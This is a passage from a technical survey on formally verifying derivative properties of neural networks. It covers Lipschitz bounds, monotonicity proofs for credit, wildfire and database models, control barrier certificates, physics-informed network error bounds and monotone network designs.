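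Width had a similar effect. For a three-layer network with 128 neurons per hidden layer, the linear bound was 35.66 after 7 seconds and 28.69 after a minute of splitting. RecurJac gave 47.23, slightly below the 49.39 from the product of norms.

The size of the input region matters just as much. For a three-layer network with 64 neurons per hidden layer, Shi and colleagues let every input vary by up to ε around one point:

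| Method | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 33.02 | 33.02 | 33.02 | 33.02 |
| LipSDP | 27.27 | 27.27 | 27.27 | 27.27 |
| RecurJac | 15.49 | 16.17 | 20.25 | 65.28 |
| Linear bounds | 15.49 | 16.00 | 17.45 | 40.34 |
| Linear bounds and splitting | 15.49 | 15.82 | 16.30 | 32.70 |

In the smallest region, all three local methods found the exact constant. In the largest, the unsplit linear bound was worse than the product of norms. LipSDP gave the best value there, even though it computes its bound for Euclidean distance and converting that bound to the largest coordinate change multiplies it by 4.

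For a Lipschitz constant, an analyst can run several methods and keep the smallest result. That does not work for monotonicity, because LipSDP and the product of norms bound only the size of the derivative, not its sign. A bank that wants to prove monotonicity over a wide range of applicants needs bounds on the individual entries of the Jacobian, and those bounds get looser as the region grows.

### Lipschitz bounds on image networks

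On images, linear bounds handled much larger networks than the exact solvers could. The table shows averages over 100 test images, without splitting, and the times are for linear bounds. TinyImageNet is a data set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Network | Product of norms | RecurJac | Linear bounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers, fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5 s |
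| MNIST, 4 layers, convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 s |
| CIFAR10, 4 layers, convolutional | 1,707,253 | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 s |
| CIFAR10, 6 layers, convolutional | 365,293,440 | 12,502,332 | 1,049,448 | 30 s |
| TinyImageNet, 4 layers, convolutional | 1,512,185 | 24,032 | 4,557 | 95 s |
| TinyImageNet, 6 layers, convolutional | 87,148,664 | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 s |

The six-layer CIFAR10 network has about 94,000 ReLUs, judging by its layer sizes, while the networks that LipMIP solves exactly have a few dozen. Shi and colleagues ran their experiments on a single GPU, which can bound many neurons at once. RecurJac's original program could not handle the CIFAR10 and TinyImageNet networks, so Shi and colleagues reimplemented its flat lines in their own framework. Across these four networks, the sloping lines gave bounds 4 to 28 times lower than the flat lines did.

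The bounds are still very large. A Lipschitz constant of 1,049,448 would allow a change of 0.001 in every input to move a class score by about 1,000, so we can learn little from it about how the network behaves. No exact values exist for comparison, but up to a minute of splitting reduced the smallest MNIST network's bound from 688 to 397, so at least 42% of the unsplit bound was error. On the convolutional MNIST network, a minute of splitting reduced the bound only from 5,473 to 5,459. That network has thousands of ReLUs instead of 40, and each split settles just one of them.

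### Derivative properties in alpha-beta-CROWN

By May 2026, users no longer had to build the enlarged graph themselves. Li and colleagues describe a Jacobian operator for the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN that adds the derivative nodes automatically. To check that a credit score increases with education, a bank would proceed as follows:

1. Write a program in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, that computes the score from the applicant's features.
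2. Apply `JacobianOP` to the score and the features, and return the entry for education as the program's output.
3. Give a lower and an upper limit for every feature.
4. Require the output to be greater than 0 and call the verifier.

The verifier accepts only strict inequalities (< and >) in output constraints, so a score with flat areas would fail the test. The bank can instead require the slope to be greater than −10⁻⁶. If education runs from 0 to 1, passing this test proves that the score never falls by more than a millionth as education rises.

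Other derivative properties need only small changes to the program. For a sensitivity cap of 2.5, the bank requires the output to be above −2.5 and below 2.5. To rank two features by their slopes, the program returns the difference between their Jacobian entries. A user who wants numbers instead of a verdict can request bounds on the slope. By default, that mode refines the bounds for up to 360 seconds. Limiting it to one iteration returns the bound without splitting.

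According to Li and colleagues, the verifier supports these operators: arithmetic, powers, exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions; ReLU, hard tanh, tanh, sigmoid, GELU and softmax; maxima, minima, sums and means; and matrix products, convolutions and operations that rearrange data. This list covers the verifier as a whole, but a Jacobian also requires a rule for the slope of each operator, so a user with an unusual architecture should first test whether the derivative graph builds.

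Products of two varying quantities are common in derivative graphs, and the verifier bounds them with McCormick envelopes, a standard pair of linear bounds on each side. For J in [L, U] and d in [0, 1], the two lower bounds are

J·d ≥ L·d and J·d ≥ J + U·d − U.

Any weighted average of the two bounds is also valid. If L is negative and U is positive, one choice of weights cancels the terms in d and leaves exactly the lower line that Shi and colleagues use. The first bound alone gives only the constant limit L once d ranges over [0, 1]. The general rule for products can therefore be as tight as the specialised one or as loose as RecurJac's, depending on the weights.

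The verifier first searches for a counterexample, then tries one pass of linear bounds, and finally splits the box. The search follows the gradient of the network's slope towards a violation, which suits smooth activations. In a ReLU network, the slope is constant on each linear piece, so its gradient is 0 almost everywhere. The search then effectively tests only its starting points and can easily miss a violation in a small region.

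Li and colleagues describe two ways to choose which feature to split. The first cuts the longest side of the box. The second multiplies the length of each side by the size of that feature's coefficient in the linear lower bound and cuts the side with the largest product. They usually prefer the second, but it needs a bound that depends on the inputs. The method of Shi and colleagues gives a constant bound on a ReLU network's slope, so every coefficient is 0 and the choice would have to be based on length alone.

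A GPU can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once. Halving the ranges of five features three times each produces 32,768 boxes, which is within that limit. With 20 features, halving each range once produces more than a million. Splitting the box therefore suits a bank that varies a few features at a time, while verifying image networks depends on splitting activations.

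## What has been proved about monotonicity in trained models?

Two studies have used derivative bounds to prove monotonicity in networks trained on the Adult data. Both cover the same five numerical features: age, education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. The studies allow these features to vary by different amounts, so a successful proof means something different in each.

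### One feature over its full range

Shi and colleagues, in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, checked the first 100 people in the test set, varying one feature at a time over its full range in the data. The table gives the number of people for whom each method proved that the high-income score increases with that feature.

| Feature | RecurJac | Linear bounds |
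|---|---|---|
| Age | 32 | 40 |
| Education | 55 | 58 |
| Capital gains | 0 | 5 |
| Capital losses | 4 | 7 |
| Weekly hours | 95 | 98 |

Neither method proved the score decreasing in any feature for anyone.

Each proof applies to one person. For 58 people, more education can never lower the score, whatever level they start from, as long as nothing else changes. Over all five features, linear bounds gave 208 proofs out of a possible 500 and RecurJac gave 186. Only five people have a proof for capital gains, so at most five can have proofs for all five features.

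The figures don't establish Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the network learned little monotonicity in capital gains and losses. RecurJac found no proofs for capital gains, but tighter bounds on the same network proved that the score rises throughout the range for at least five people. Linear bounds may have missed other cases in the same way. Bounds tend to loosen as the range grows, and capital gains in the Adult data run from 0 to 99,999 dollars, or about 13 standard deviations, compared with about 5 for age. The width of the range can't be the whole explanation, though, since weekly hours cover about 8 standard deviations and have the most proofs.

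Because only one feature varies, one could easily look for real violations by computing each person's score at a thousand levels of capital gains and checking whether it ever drops. The study counts only proofs, so the other 292 cases remain inconclusive.

### Five features in a growing box

Laurel, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesizing Precise Static Analyzers for Automatic Differentiation*, let all five features vary together. Their network has 87 inputs, two hidden layers of 10 tanh neurons and one output score. Around each of 100 test people, they placed a box that extends ε standard deviations in both directions for each of the five features, with the other 82 inputs fixed. One reverse pass per box bounds all five slopes, so each value of ε produces 500 bounds. A bound counts as a success if it lies entirely above or below 0.

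They compared plain intervals, standard zonotopes and their own analyser, Pasado, which also uses zonotopes but encloses a whole chain-rule product in one step instead of treating each operation separately. They plot the number of successes as curves and describe the trend without listing the counts:

| Radius ε | Change in age, either way | Successes out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | Each box is one person, so almost every slope should have a definite sign |
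| From 0.05 | 8 months | Intervals drop sharply |
| Up to 0.2 | 2.7 years | Zonotopes and Pasado give similar counts |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 2.7 to 8 years | Zonotopes fall almost to zero, Pasado stays high |
| Above 0.6 | more than 8 years | All three fail for most features |

At a radius of 0.6, education can vary by about a year and a half either way and weekly hours by about seven.

The average run times were 0.079 seconds for intervals, 12 seconds for zonotopes and 39 seconds for Pasado. The paper does not specify whether one run covers a single box or all 100, and neither does the 2025 monograph by Singh and colleagues, which repeats the figures. If a run covers one box, Pasado needs about 65 minutes to cover all 100 at each radius. Either way, Pasado takes roughly three times as long as zonotopes and 500 times as long as intervals.

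The zonotope results also show that a proof can fail even when the slope keeps its sign throughout the box. All three analyses ran on the same network and the same boxes, so wherever Pasado succeeded and zonotopes did not, the zonotope bounds were too loose. Above 0.6 there is no better method to compare with, so the failures could come from loose bounds or from slopes that change sign within the box.

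### Why the two sets of results are not comparable

The 58% for education cannot be compared with Pasado's success rate at any radius, because the input regions differ. At a radius of 0.4, education varies by about 2 years in total in Pasado's region, compared with 15 in the other study, but four other features vary too. The two groups also trained different networks, and some networks are more monotone than others.

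The two papers also count successes differently. Laurel and colleagues count a proof that the slope has either sign, while Shi and colleagues report the two directions separately. If the network gave lower scores to people with more education, proving this would add to Pasado's total, even though it would refute the rule a bank wants to verify. A fair comparison would run both methods on one network with the same boxes and a fixed direction for each feature.

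### A wildfire detector

In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) verified part of a system that looks for wildfires from the air. The work was a collaboration between the Israeli defence company Elbit Systems and the Hebrew University. A first network picks out suspicious patches in infrared images. A second compares each patch with the same patch in an earlier frame and computes a score, and the system raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The requirement is that a stronger fire signal does not lower this score.

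No single input represents the strength of a fire. The second network receives two images of 25 × 25 pixels, or 1,250 numbers, and a stronger fire brightens several pixels in fixed proportions. Refaeli and colleagues therefore put an extra layer in front of the network. Its only input is the intensity s, and it computes

L(s) = b + s·t,

where b holds the two background images and t is the pattern of the fire, with zeros for the earlier image. This is an ordinary affine layer with weights t and bias b, so a verifier can treat it as part of the network. The 1,250 inputs have become one.

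For each background and fire pattern, the verifier had to prove that the score for every s from 1 to 2 is at least the score at s = 1. The score at s = 1 was computed first, so this is a standard constraint on one output.

This requirement is weaker than monotonicity because the score may rise and then fall, as long as it stays above its starting value. A verifier could prove full monotonicity by bounding the slope of the extended network with respect to s. That slope is a single derivative that adds up the effects of all the pixels, each weighted by the fire pattern.

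The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN settled all 2,011 queries, each in under five minutes on one CPU:

| Outcome | Queries | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 1,134 (56%) | 237 s |
| Refuted | 877 (44%) | 212 s |
| Timed out | 0 | – |

Since full monotonicity implies the weaker property, it can hold for at most 1,134 of these pairs. That is a poor result for a network that Refaeli and colleagues describe as already part of an operational system. However, they don't report how far the scores fell, and some of the drops may be tiny. A drop affects the alarm only if it takes the score below the threshold.

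A second property was much harder to check. It required the score to stay above the alarm threshold for every permitted combination of intensity, sensor blur and position of the fire within a pixel, so four inputs varied instead of one. The extended network was also more complicated, because Refaeli and colleagues replaced the manufacturer's blur formula with a small neural network that approximates it. The verifier proved 548 of these queries and refuted 212, but 1,251 timed out, even with a GPU and four hours for each.

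The engineers now study the monotonicity counterexamples to find which background textures and fire patterns cause the failures, and use the results to choose additional training data. When verification times out, they adjust the input ranges or the solver's settings. They do not yet consider verification ready for their standard development process, partly because industrial networks are often larger than this one, which has 92,481 parameters.

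### Security classifiers and earthquake models

A proof that covers only inputs near test examples is of limited use against an attacker, who can choose inputs unlike any in the test set. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) therefore proves monotonicity for every possible input. One of its classifiers detects cryptojacking, in which a website secretly uses visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Such sites often run many web workers, which are background tasks in the browser, so adding web workers must never lower a site's suspicion score. More generally, if adding content never lowers the score, an attacker cannot hide malicious behaviour by adding harmless-looking material.

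These classifiers, which are not neural networks, add up the values of logic rules such as "if the site does not use WebAssembly and has at most one web worker, add −1.99". The score changes only in jumps, which a derivative check would miss, so the verifier instead searches for two inputs whose scores are in the wrong order. In one example, it finds a site with three web workers that scores lower than an otherwise identical site with one. Training then continues under the constraint that this pair must be scored in the right order, and the process repeats until the verifier proves the property.

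Chen and colleagues trained a detector of Twitter spam accounts to satisfy five global properties at once, which reduced its accuracy somewhat. Its true positive rate was 5.4% lower and its false positive rate 0.1% higher than those of an unconstrained model built with XGBoost, a widely used program for training ensembles of decision trees. They also discuss ART, an earlier method for training neural networks with global guarantees. ART's guarantee requires a particular training loss to reach zero, which never happened in its experiments.

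Decision trees allow another shortcut. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) studies models that predict whether the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake, where the predicted risk must not fall as the shaking gets stronger. For the monotone model, a single query comparing two inputs took 480 seconds. But the model's score is a sum of trees, so it is enough to prove that no tree's output falls as shaking increases, and each of those queries is small.

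Checking each tree separately can fail to prove that a monotone ensemble is monotone. If one tree drops by 1 exactly where another rises by 2, their sum still rises, but the first tree fails its check. The test that multiplies the weights along every path of a neural network can likewise fail on a monotone network.

### Databases and video streaming

Some monotonicity requirements in computing follow from logic. Before a database runs a query, it estimates how many rows the query will return. A search for customers under 40 cannot return fewer rows than a search for customers under 30, so its estimate should not be lower either. Neural networks can make these estimates more accurately than traditional methods, but *MonoM* (Yi, Feng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a well-known network, MSCN, breaks this rule. Yi, Feng and colleagues call such violations a significant barrier to using learned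 estimators in production.

Their remedy measures how often an estimator satisfies the rule on a set of queries and penalizes violations during training. The penalty improved both monotonicity and accuracy. Training with it does not guarantee that no violations remain, and one could still occur when a database runs a query outside the set.

Some work has attempted proofs for such networks. *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros* (2023) presents a system that trains and verifies networks in a loop so that they satisfy properties chosen by the user. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports that the annual competition includes a benchmark of this kind, with four networks for estimating row counts and five for choosing the quality of a video stream. For both types, the queries check monotonicity in its relational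 form, by comparing the outputs for two inputs, so they need no derivatives.

### How much of a real requirement the proofs cover

In credit scoring, one of the regulated fields that Wurm lists, lenders mostly don't need a separate proof of monotonicity. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) describes boosted trees with built-in monotonicity constraints as the de facto standard, and cites a benchmark in which deep networks did no better than boosted trees on standard credit data. The closest examples for neural networks are the loan-default and chest X-ray models that *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* checked with an integer program. None of the studies discussed here covers insurance pricing.

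A bank's rule about education would have to hold for every possible applicant, in a stated direction, on the model the bank uses. Even a perfect success rate in the Adult studies would cover only 100 people, with their categorical features fixed. Predicted income is also a stand-in, since nobody regulates that score. The wildfire study examines a network from a working system and specifies the direction, but its proofs apply only to the 1,134 backgrounds and fire patterns for which they succeeded. Chen and colleagues cover every input, but for a different kind of model that they trained for the purpose.

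None of these studies uses derivative bounds to prove a complete requirement of the kind a regulator would set. The bounds are more useful for explaining individual decisions. If a bank wants to assure one applicant that more education would not have lowered her score, it needs a proof only for her, with her other details fixed. Shi and colleagues obtained such proofs for 58 of 100 people.

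## What do derivative bounds prove about controllers and physics models?

A controller reads the state of a machine, such as its position and speed, and sets an input, such as a motor force. Engineers often prove that a controlled system is stable or safe using a certificate, a function of the state that must change in a fixed direction as the system moves. A trained network can serve as the certificate. The certificate's rate of change is its gradient multiplied by the state's rate of change, so checking the certificate requires bounding derivatives over a whole region of states.

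### Lyapunov and barrier conditions

A Lyapunov function V shows that a system settles at an equilibrium. V is 0 at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. If the state x moves with velocity f(x), V changes at the rate ∇V(x)·f(x), which must be negative everywhere except at the equilibrium.

For a system that moves in discrete steps, from x to x⁺, the condition is V(x⁺) < V(x). This compares two outputs and needs no derivative. Li and colleagues verify it directly and use Jacobians for continuous time. At the equilibrium the two sides are equal, so a strict test always fails there. Their example therefore allows a small tolerance:

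V(x⁺) − V(x) + 0.1·V(x) < 10⁻⁶.

Each step leaves V below 0.9 times its old value plus 10⁻⁶, so V eventually drops to about 10⁻⁵. This proves that the state gets close to the equilibrium, but not that it converges to it. The argument also assumes that the state stays in the box the verifier checked, and the state can leave that box even while V is falling. To rule this out, an engineer must find a value c for which all states with V ≤ c lie inside the box, and start the system in one of those states.

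A barrier function B certifies safety instead of stability. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, verify such functions for systems whose velocity is f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the control input and has fixed limits. B must be negative at every unsafe state. Wherever B(x) ≥ 0, it must also satisfy

∇B(x)·f(x) + maxᵤ ∇B(x)·g(x)u + α(B(x)) ≥ 0,

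where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. On the edge of the certified set, B is 0 and the last term vanishes, so some input must stop B from falling. Further inside, B may fall, but only slowly. With α(B) = B, the choice in the experiments, B can shrink exponentially but never crosses 0.

Here is a one-dimensional case. Suppose the state moves with velocity x + u, where u lies between −1 and 1, and the safe states run from −1 to 1. Without control, the state drifts away from 0. A network with two tanh neurons serves as the barrier:

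B(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − tanh(2).

B is about 0.56 at x = 0, exactly 0 at x = −1 and x = 1, and negative beyond them. For x in [0, 1], the slope of the first tanh lies in [0.07, 0.42] and that of the second in [0.42, 1], so B′(x) lies in [−0.93, 0]. With u = −1, the velocity lies in [−1, 0]. The product of B′(x) and the velocity is therefore at least 0, and so is B on this interval, so the condition holds. By symmetry, u = 1 works on [−1, 0]. These two interval calculations prove that suitable inputs can keep the state between −1 and 1.

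If a weaker motor limits u to the range from −0.5 to 0.5, the velocity at x = 1 is at least 0.5. B′ is −0.93 there, so B falls at a rate of at least 0.46 whatever the controller does. The condition fails, although the bounds on B′ are the same as before. A derivative bound therefore proves nothing about safety until we combine it with a model of the machine and the limits on its inputs. Even when the condition holds, it guarantees only that a suitable input exists at each state, not that the installed controller applies one.

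### Linear bounds for barrier networks

The linear bounds of Shi and colleagues allow each activation's slope to take any value in a fixed range, regardless of the neuron's input. Vertovec and colleagues keep that connection for smooth activations by enclosing the slope between two lines. For a tanh neuron with input y in [0, 1], the slope falls from 1 to 0.42, and

1 − 0.58y ≤ tanh′(y) ≤ 1.09 − 0.58y.

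The gap between the lines is 0.09, while the constant range [0.42, 1] is 0.58 wide. This idea doesn't help with an undecided ReLU, because its slope can still be anything from 0 to 1.

The chain rule then multiplies the Jacobians of successive layers, and both factors of each product vary with the state. Vertovec and colleagues bound these products with McCormick envelopes, as alpha-beta-CROWN does. They average the envelope's two lower bounds and its two upper bounds, and replace each factor by its own linear bounds. Repeating this layer by layer bounds every entry of the gradient between two linear functions of the state. To bound the barrier condition, they then multiply the gradient by the dynamics. They replace the dynamics terms f and g by first-order Taylor expansions, each with a box that contains the remainder, and apply the McCormick envelopes again.

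The verifier divides the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. A linear function on a simplex takes its smallest value at a corner, so each piece is easy to check. If the bounds neither prove nor refute the condition on a piece, the verifier splits the piece by cutting its longest edge. Most cuts occur where B or the left side of the condition is close to 0.

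Vertovec and colleagues ran tests on six systems with two to four state variables, including a drone avoiding an obstacle and a cart balancing a pole. All the networks used tanh activations. They ran the tests on a desktop computer with a 6 GB graphics card and compared the run times with those of dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear formulas.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Linear bounds | Regions examined | dReal |
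|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.7 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.8 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25 s | 25,446 | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.9 s | 4,608 | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | not applicable |

The linear bounds proved the condition over the whole state space in all six cases, and were more than 300 times faster than dReal on the two systems that dReal finished. Vertovec and colleagues did not compare them with branch-and-bound methods for ReLU barriers, because the networks would have been different, so the speedup is shown only against SMT solving. Network size explains little of the variation in verification time, since four of the networks have two layers of 64 neurons but took from under 2 seconds to 36 minutes to verify.

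The check can pass even when the system leaves the region being verified. For example, suppose a system moves at constant velocity 1 on the region [−1, 1], every state there counts as safe, and B is 1 everywhere. The gradient of B is 0 and α(B) is 1, so the condition holds throughout the region. But the system still leaves the region at x = 1 and enters states that the verifier never examined. To rule this out, B must also be negative along the region's boundary, or something else must keep the state inside.

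### Physics models and their residuals

Networks can also approximate solutions of differential equations. The heat equation in one dimension, for example, is

∂u/∂t = κ·∂²u/∂x²,

where u(x, t) is the temperature at position x and time t. A physics-informed neural network v(x, t) is trained to satisfy such an equation. Its residual is the difference between the two sides,

R(x, t) = ∂v/∂t − κ·∂²v/∂x²,

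and training makes this difference small at sampled points.

A small residual at the sampled points does not guarantee a small residual between them. For example, sin(100πx) is 0 at every multiple of 0.01 but reaches 1 between them. Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen (2026) point out in *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* that networks can represent very localised features, so point values alone do not yield tight guaranteed bounds.

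A verifier therefore needs bounds on second derivatives over whole regions. If a neuron applies σ to an input z that depends on x, the chain rule gives

(σ(z))″ = σ″(z)·(z′)² + σ′(z)·z″.

The bounds on values, first derivatives and second derivatives have to pass through the network together. The activation must be smooth, so these models usually use tanh.

The starting point was ∂-CROWN, which Eiras, Bibi and colleagues first presented in 2023. It extends linear bound propagation to partial derivatives. Gründler and colleagues describe it as certifying the largest residual anywhere in a continuous region. ∂-CROWN already used McCormick envelopes for the products of derivatives. Vertovec and colleagues say their version avoids an additional forward pass through the network by expressing the bounds in terms of each layer's inputs.

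A function can have a residual of 0 everywhere and still be the wrong solution. For example, v = 0 satisfies the heat equation exactly, but it is wrong for a rod that starts out hot. To bound the error, we also need bounds on the mismatch in the initial and boundary conditions, and a theorem that converts all these bounds into a maximum distance from the true solution.

### From a residual bound to an error bound

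Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen (2025), in *Trustworthy AI in numerics*, supply this last step for the heat and wave equations. They force the boundary values to be 0 by multiplying the network by x(1 − x) in each direction. For the heat equation, their theorem then has the form

error ≤ a·(initial mismatch) + b·(residual),

where both quantities on the right are L² norms. On their test region, which has volume 1, an L² norm is simply a root mean square. In one dimension with κ = 0.1, a is about 4.48 and b about 4.83. The verifier proved that the initial mismatch is at most 0.000073 and the residual at most 0.000997, so the error is at most 0.0051 at every time from 0 to 1.

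Computing a guaranteed root mean square of the residual requires higher-order derivatives than the equation contains. Haugen and colleagues divide space and time into small cells and replace the residual in each cell by its linear approximation at the centre, whose square they can integrate exactly. They then limit the approximation error using bounds on the residual's second derivatives. The residual already contains second derivatives of the network, so the method needs network derivatives up to order four.

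A simpler rule that uses only the value at the centre needs one fewer order of derivative, but its guarantees are much weaker. For the initial mismatch above, the estimate from cell centres was 0.000070. The tangent rule guaranteed an upper bound of 0.000073, while the simpler rule guaranteed only 0.0031, about 44 times the estimate.

The method bounds a derivative over a cell by computing its exact value at the centre and then bounding, layer by layer, how much it can change within the cell. If two factors are 2 and 3 at the centre and each can change by up to 0.1, their product can change by at most 2.1 × 3.1 − 6 = 0.51. When cells are small, these bounds are close to the exact values.

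The networks in the tests had two to four hidden layers of 128 or 256 neurons. The estimated residual in this table comes from the tangents without any allowance for error:

| Equation and space dimensions | Estimated residual | Proved residual | Proved error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, 1 | 0.00099 | 0.00100 | 0.0051 |
| Heat, 2 | 0.00101 | 0.00102 | 0.0037 |
| Heat, 3 | 0.00100 | 0.00190 | 0.0056 |
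| Wave, 1 | 0.0064 | 0.0064 | 0.028 |
| Wave, 2 | 0.0067 | 0.0070 | 0.026 |
| Wave, 3 | 0.0030 | 0.0107 | 0.040 |

The wave equation error includes the solution's slopes and its rate of change, so it is not comparable with the heat equation errors in the table. A second theorem for the heat equation also covers slopes, with bounds from 0.019 to 0.035.

The absolute errors for the heat equation are small in every dimension, but the solution also shrinks as heat escapes. At the final time, the known exact solution has a root mean square of about 0.26 in one dimension and 0.018 in three, so the guarantee allows a relative error of about 2% in one dimension and 30% in three.

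The computation also becomes difficult in three dimensions. The one-dimensional tests used 250,000 cells for the residual. The three-dimensional wave test used a billion, and the proved bound on the residual was still 3.6 times the estimate.

If the proved error bound exceeds the user's target, the algorithm halves the cells and tries again. It may never stop, even for a network that meets the target, because the theorem can overstate the error. A large bound therefore doesn't show that the network misses the target. The approach also needs a theorem with explicit constants for each equation. Haugen and colleagues prove one for each of these two linear equations.

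### Certified norms from above and below

Gründler and colleagues compute upper and lower bounds on the norms of a network and its first two derivatives. Their method, AdaQuad, encloses these quantities on boxes with interval arithmetic and adds up the results. It also applies to the residuals of a class of second-order differential equations. A lower bound above the user's tolerance proves that the residual is too large, which an upper bound cannot do.

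In each round, AdaQuad splits the boxes that contribute most to the gap between the two bounds, selecting enough of them to account for at least a chosen share of the gap. If that share is one half and splitting a box halves its contribution, each round removes at least a quarter of the remaining gap, and 30 rounds leave less than 0.02% of the original gap.

In one experiment, Gründler and colleagues trained 200 networks to reproduce a narrow peak, 100 with one layer of 200 neurons and 100 with three layers of 32. The gap relative to the norm started about ten times higher for the three-layer networks. Most of the refinement took place around the peak. Their experiments cover only one and two input dimensions.

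For a second-order equation, AdaQuad needs derivatives only up to order two. But the error of its interval enclosures shrinks only in proportion to the width of the boxes, whereas the error of the tangent rule shrinks with the square of the width.

An L² bound also allows large residuals in small parts of the region. A residual that is 1 on a millionth of the region and 0 elsewhere has a root mean square of only 0.001. This is harmless for the error theorems of Haugen and colleagues, which use the same norm. But an engineer who needs the equation to hold closely at every point has to bound the maximum residual, as ∂-CROWN does.

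### Using second derivatives to bound outputs

Derivative bounds can also help with ordinary verification, where the property concerns only the network's output. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, bound the largest output of a smooth network f within a distance r of a point c. They use three bounds:

- f(c) + L₀·r
- f(c) + ‖∇f(c)‖·r + ½·L₁·r²
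- f(c) + ‖∇f(c)‖·r + ½·λ·r² + ⅙·L₂·r³

L₀, L₁ and L₂ are Lipschitz constants of the network, its gradient and its Hessian. The number λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at c, or 0 if that eigenvalue is negative. Automatic differentiation gives the gradient and the Hessian at c, so only the Lipschitz constants require bounds that hold over a region.

Take a single tanh neuron at c = 1, where L₀ = 1, L₁ = 0.77 and L₂ = 2. The slope at c is 0.42 and the second derivative is negative, so λ = 0:

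| Upper bound on the output | r = 0.5 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value only | 1.26 | 2.76 |
| Value and gradient | 1.07 | 3.14 |
| Value, gradient and Hessian | 1.01 | 4.27 |
| True maximum | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The Hessian helps in the small region and makes the bound worse in the large one, where the cubic term dominates. Entesari and Fazlyab derive the radii at which the order changes. For example, the third bound is at least as tight as the second whenever

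r ≤ 3(L₁ − λ)/L₂,

which is 1.15 for this neuron. Once they have the third bound, the other two cost almost nothing, so they compute all three and keep the smallest.

The main difficulty is finding a valid L₂ for a deep network. Entesari and Fazlyab compute it layer by layer from the constants of the preceding layers. One term of their formula contains the cube of the preceding layers' Lipschitz constant, so overestimating that constant by a factor of two makes the term eight times too large.

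Boxes also make the bounds looser, because the constants are defined using Euclidean distance. If 100 features can each vary by 0.1 in either direction, each corner of the box is a distance of 1 from the centre, and the remainder term has to use that distance. The quadratic term for a box also contains the number of inputs as a factor.

If a Taylor bound exceeds the allowed output, the result is inconclusive, and the verifier can split the input region into smaller boxes. Halving the radius divides the cubic term by eight, so the bounds tighten quickly once the boxes are small. However, splitting is practical only when few inputs vary.

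## When is it better to build monotonicity in than to check it afterwards?

If a bank knows before training that its score must never fall as education rises, it can choose a network design that guarantees this, so it doesn't have to prove this about the trained weights. But the design limits which functions the network can learn, and the simplest design limits them severely.

### Non-negative weights

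The simplest design, which *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) traces back to Archer and Wang in 1993, uses only non-negative weights and non-decreasing activations. The proof that the output never falls when an input rises takes two lines:

1. If none of a layer's inputs falls, none of its weighted sums falls, because every weight is at least 0.
2. A non-decreasing activation keeps it that way, so none of the next layer's inputs falls either, and the argument repeats up to the output.

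Ordinary training can make a weight negative. To prevent this, designers train an unrestricted number v and use v² or |v| as the weight. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) uses v².

Most credit models need to be monotonic in only some features. If a feature must lower the score, as debt must, its first-layer weights can be written as −|v|, where v is a trainable parameter. A feature with no required direction can have first-layer weights of any sign. All later weights must still be non-negative.

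With ReLU, this design can represent only convex functions. ReLU is convex, and neither non-negative sums nor further ReLUs destroy convexity. Each additional year of education must then add at least as much to the score as the year before, so the bank cannot have a benefit that tapers off. For example, suppose the ideal score is min(e, 1) for e between 0 and 2, which rises to 1 and then stays flat. A convex function g satisfies g(1) ≤ (g(0) + g(2))/2. If g is never more than δ away from the ideal score, then

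1 − δ ≤ (δ + 1 + δ)/2,

so δ is at least 0.25. Adding more neurons cannot reduce this error.

### Designs that allow diminishing returns

One remedy is to use a flipped ReLU, −ReLU(−x), in some of the neurons. It equals min(x, 0), so it is non-decreasing like ReLU but concave, and it lets a network represent min(e, 1) exactly as 1 − ReLU(1 − e). *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) summarises a 2023 design by Runje and Shankaranarayana that mixes three versions of an activation in this way. It adds no trainable parameters and can approximate any continuous monotone function.

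Max-Monotone Networks, which Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) introduce in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, take a minimum instead:

N(x) = minⱼ Nⱼ(gⱼ(x)).

g₀ returns the largest input, and each other gⱼ returns the largest of several weighted sums of the inputs, with non-negative weights. Each Nⱼ is a one-input network with non-negative weights. The minimum of increasing functions is increasing, but the minimum of convex functions need not be convex. Two branches, e and the constant 1, are enough for min(e, 1). Alavi and colleagues prove that these networks can approximate as closely as desired any continuous increasing function with bounded partial derivatives on a unit box.

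Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, start from a different kind of network. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network places a trainable curve on each connection instead of a single weight, so a user can plot how each connection transforms its input. The curves are splines, smooth curves whose shape depends on a list of coefficients. A spline increases if its coefficients do, so the monotone version, MKAN, computes them from unrestricted numbers ω:

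γ₁ = ω₁ and γₖ = γₖ₋₁ + exp(ωₖ).

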